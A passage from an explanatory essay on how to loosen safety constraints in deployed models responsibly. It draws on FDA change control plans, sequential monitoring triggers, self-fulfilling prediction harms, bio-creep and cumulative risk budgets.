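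The FDA suggests that the plan list only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness and must keep the device within its intended use. The plan can therefore cover correcting an error, but it leaves little room to accept more risk than the margin allows. If a version fails its tests because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. Departing from the plan usually requires a new application, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court if a manufacturer doesn't submit one. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too, so a company can't change the pass mark after seeing the results.

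*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan, to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and its developers compared its performance in subgroups with the previous version's to confirm that it wasn't unacceptably worse in any of them. But an update can meet the same target and still perform worse than the original. If the target were 80% and the original had achieved 90%, an update at 82% would pass. To address this, the FDA asks manufacturers in its guidance to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version.

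These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The FDA kept the same three parts when it reissued its guidance in August 2025. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt similar plans.

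Generative AI is harder to fit into this system, partly because a device may depend on a model that another company updates. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options for controlling changes range from internal records to FDA authorisation before each change, and change control plans are one possible tool. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency aims to draft guidance on generative AI in the 2027 fiscal year.

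Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper also considers whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in the experience of the blog's lawyers, has been reluctant to make it. The trade makes sense only if monitoring can detect harm quickly and someone is ready to act on it.

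### Monitoring with a trigger

Before it raises the limit, the lender should decide what default rate it will tolerate among the newly accepted borrowers. Otherwise, the team may find reasons to call any result acceptable. For example, the lender might set the maximum at 10%, its break-even rate.

Checking an ordinary statistical test every month would cause too many false triggers. A test with a 5% error rate is wrong 5% of the time if the lender looks once, but about 19% of the time if it looks ten times as the data accumulate. A sequential test avoids this problem. The lender starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each loan by comparing two hypotheses, a default rate of 10% and a default rate of 15%:

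$$\text{default: multiply by }\frac{0.15}{0.10}=1.5\qquad\text{repayment: multiply by }\frac{0.85}{0.90}\approx 0.944$$

If the score reaches 20, the lender restores the old limit. At a true default rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944), so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of restoring the old limit by mistake is therefore at most 5%, however often the lender checks the score.

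| True default rate | Average number of loans before the trigger | Average loss by then, in units of profit on a good loan |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | More than a third of the time, it never triggers | 0.2 per loan, indefinitely |
| 15% | About 255 | About 130 |
| 25% | About 55 | About 80 |

The first row shows the drawback of designing the test around a rate of 15%. A lender that cares about smaller excesses should choose a closer alternative and accept a slower test. The figures also depend on each outcome arriving before the next loan and on borrowers defaulting independently. Real defaults take months to appear and cluster in recessions, so the lender should cap the number of new loans until the first outcomes arrive.

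Subgroups need their own checks, but if the lender ran this test on 20 groups, the chance of at least one false trigger could be as high as 64%. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 in each group keeps that chance below 5%, but the test then needs about 500 loans to a group to detect a 15% default rate there. If the group receives one loan in twenty, the lender will have made 10,000 loans by then. It is better to choose in advance a few groups for which the score is least reliable or a mistake would do the most harm.

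The old limit must also be easy to restore. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. A designer should test restoring the limit before loosening it, and should give someone outside the product team the authority to restore it. Restoring the limit prevents further harm but doesn't cancel bad loans or retrieve dangerous information.

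If a loosened constraint is tightened again only after evidence of harm, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to tighten it. For serious harms, a designer can reverse this burden by giving the looser limit an expiry date, so that the old limit returns automatically unless new evidence shows that the failure rate is acceptable. Similarly, European banks must keep some safety margins until they have fixed the underlying problem.

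### Accurate predictions can hide harm

Monitoring whether a model's predictions come true isn't enough when those predictions affect what happens. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only those with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

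The next table uses invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind. The last column shows the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model predicted a better outcome for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | All survivors | AUC |
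|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| After, when only patients with slow-growing tumours do | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, but the model's AUC rises because the rule harms patients who already had worse predicted outcomes. Someone who monitored only the AUC would call the change a success.

The AUC can also fall when the score is helping patients. If doctors start giving statins to people with high heart risk scores, some of those people avoid heart attacks, so their outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. But the AUC also falls if doctors stop giving statins to people with low scores who were benefiting from them, because those people then have more heart attacks. Telling whether a fall reflects benefit or harm therefore requires knowing which treatments changed and what effect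 they have.

Checking calibration would reveal a problem in the cancer example, because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to 30%, its predictions would be right again, but the harmful rule would remain. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's treatment. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a past rule that treated everyone or no one, but the problem doesn't depend on those details.

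They recommend tracking treatments and patients' outcomes, ideally in a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model. Comparing outcomes before and after a change gives weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time. A health system that loosens a constraint could keep the old limit in a few randomly chosen clinics for a while, to allow a fair comparison after approval as well.

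Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise earlier FDA principles for focusing mainly on predictive performance. The 2024 guidance also expects manufacturers to monitor adverse events, but that might not catch this kind of harm. When a patient with terminal cancer dies without radiotherapy, as the model predicted, it may not occur to anyone to report the death as a software fault.

### Many small loosenings

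Each loosening may look reasonable by itself while their combined effect is dangerous. Suppose designers propose ten unsafe changes over several years, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing review. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If the reviewers use the same flawed test every time, their mistakes won't be independent. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that all ten changes pass and a 95% chance that none does. The chance that at least one passes is lower than it would be if the mistakes were independent, but the result is much worse because all ten pass together.

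Small losses can accumulate even when no single change is obviously unsafe. Suppose the hospital alarm detects 95% of unstable patients, and each update may lower that figure by 1 point from the previous version. After ten updates it could detect only 85% and miss three times as many patients as the original. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this gradual decline "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval policy didn't control the overall error rate. Policies that did control it limited the decline and still approved most useful changes.

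People also get used to warning signs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this damage, but each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to accept the risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that they mostly followed their organisation's rules, and that the rules and expectations gradually shifted. The final launch took place in colder weather than any before it, which made the seals stiffer.

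The 24 earlier shuttle missions without such a disaster were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they were compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per launch. A company that loosens a filter several times without an incident can also overestimate its safety, especially if it changes its filters as often as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

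A cumulative risk budget is one proposed solution to this problem. The simplest version limits the total chance of approving an unsafe change. If a company allows 5% for ten reviews, each review gets 0.5%, and the chance that any unsafe change passes is at most 5%, whether or not the mistakes are independent. The stricter limit less than doubles the number of cases needed. Ruling out a failure rate of 3% takes about 100 cases without a failure at the usual 5% error level, and about 175 at 0.5%. If the number of changes is unknown, the company can give the first review 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on.

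That version doesn't limit how much worse the system gets through changes that pass correctly, so the company needs a second budget for the total increase in harm since the system's original version. In the hospital example, the alarm might never be allowed to fall below 93%, however many updates there are. For each loosening, the company should subtract from this budget the largest increase in harm that the data can't rule out. When the budget runs out, further loosening has to wait until the company improves the model or collects better evidence.

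Budgets like these handle the arithmetic well, but they depend on conditions that may not last. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that standard methods for controlling errors across many reviews assume that the data keep coming from the same population. Developers may also change what they propose after seeing which earlier updates passed. And a budget can't prevent the shift in standards that Vaughan described if the team using it can also increase it. The people who set the original tolerated risk should therefore decide on any increase, with a record of every loosening since then in front of them.
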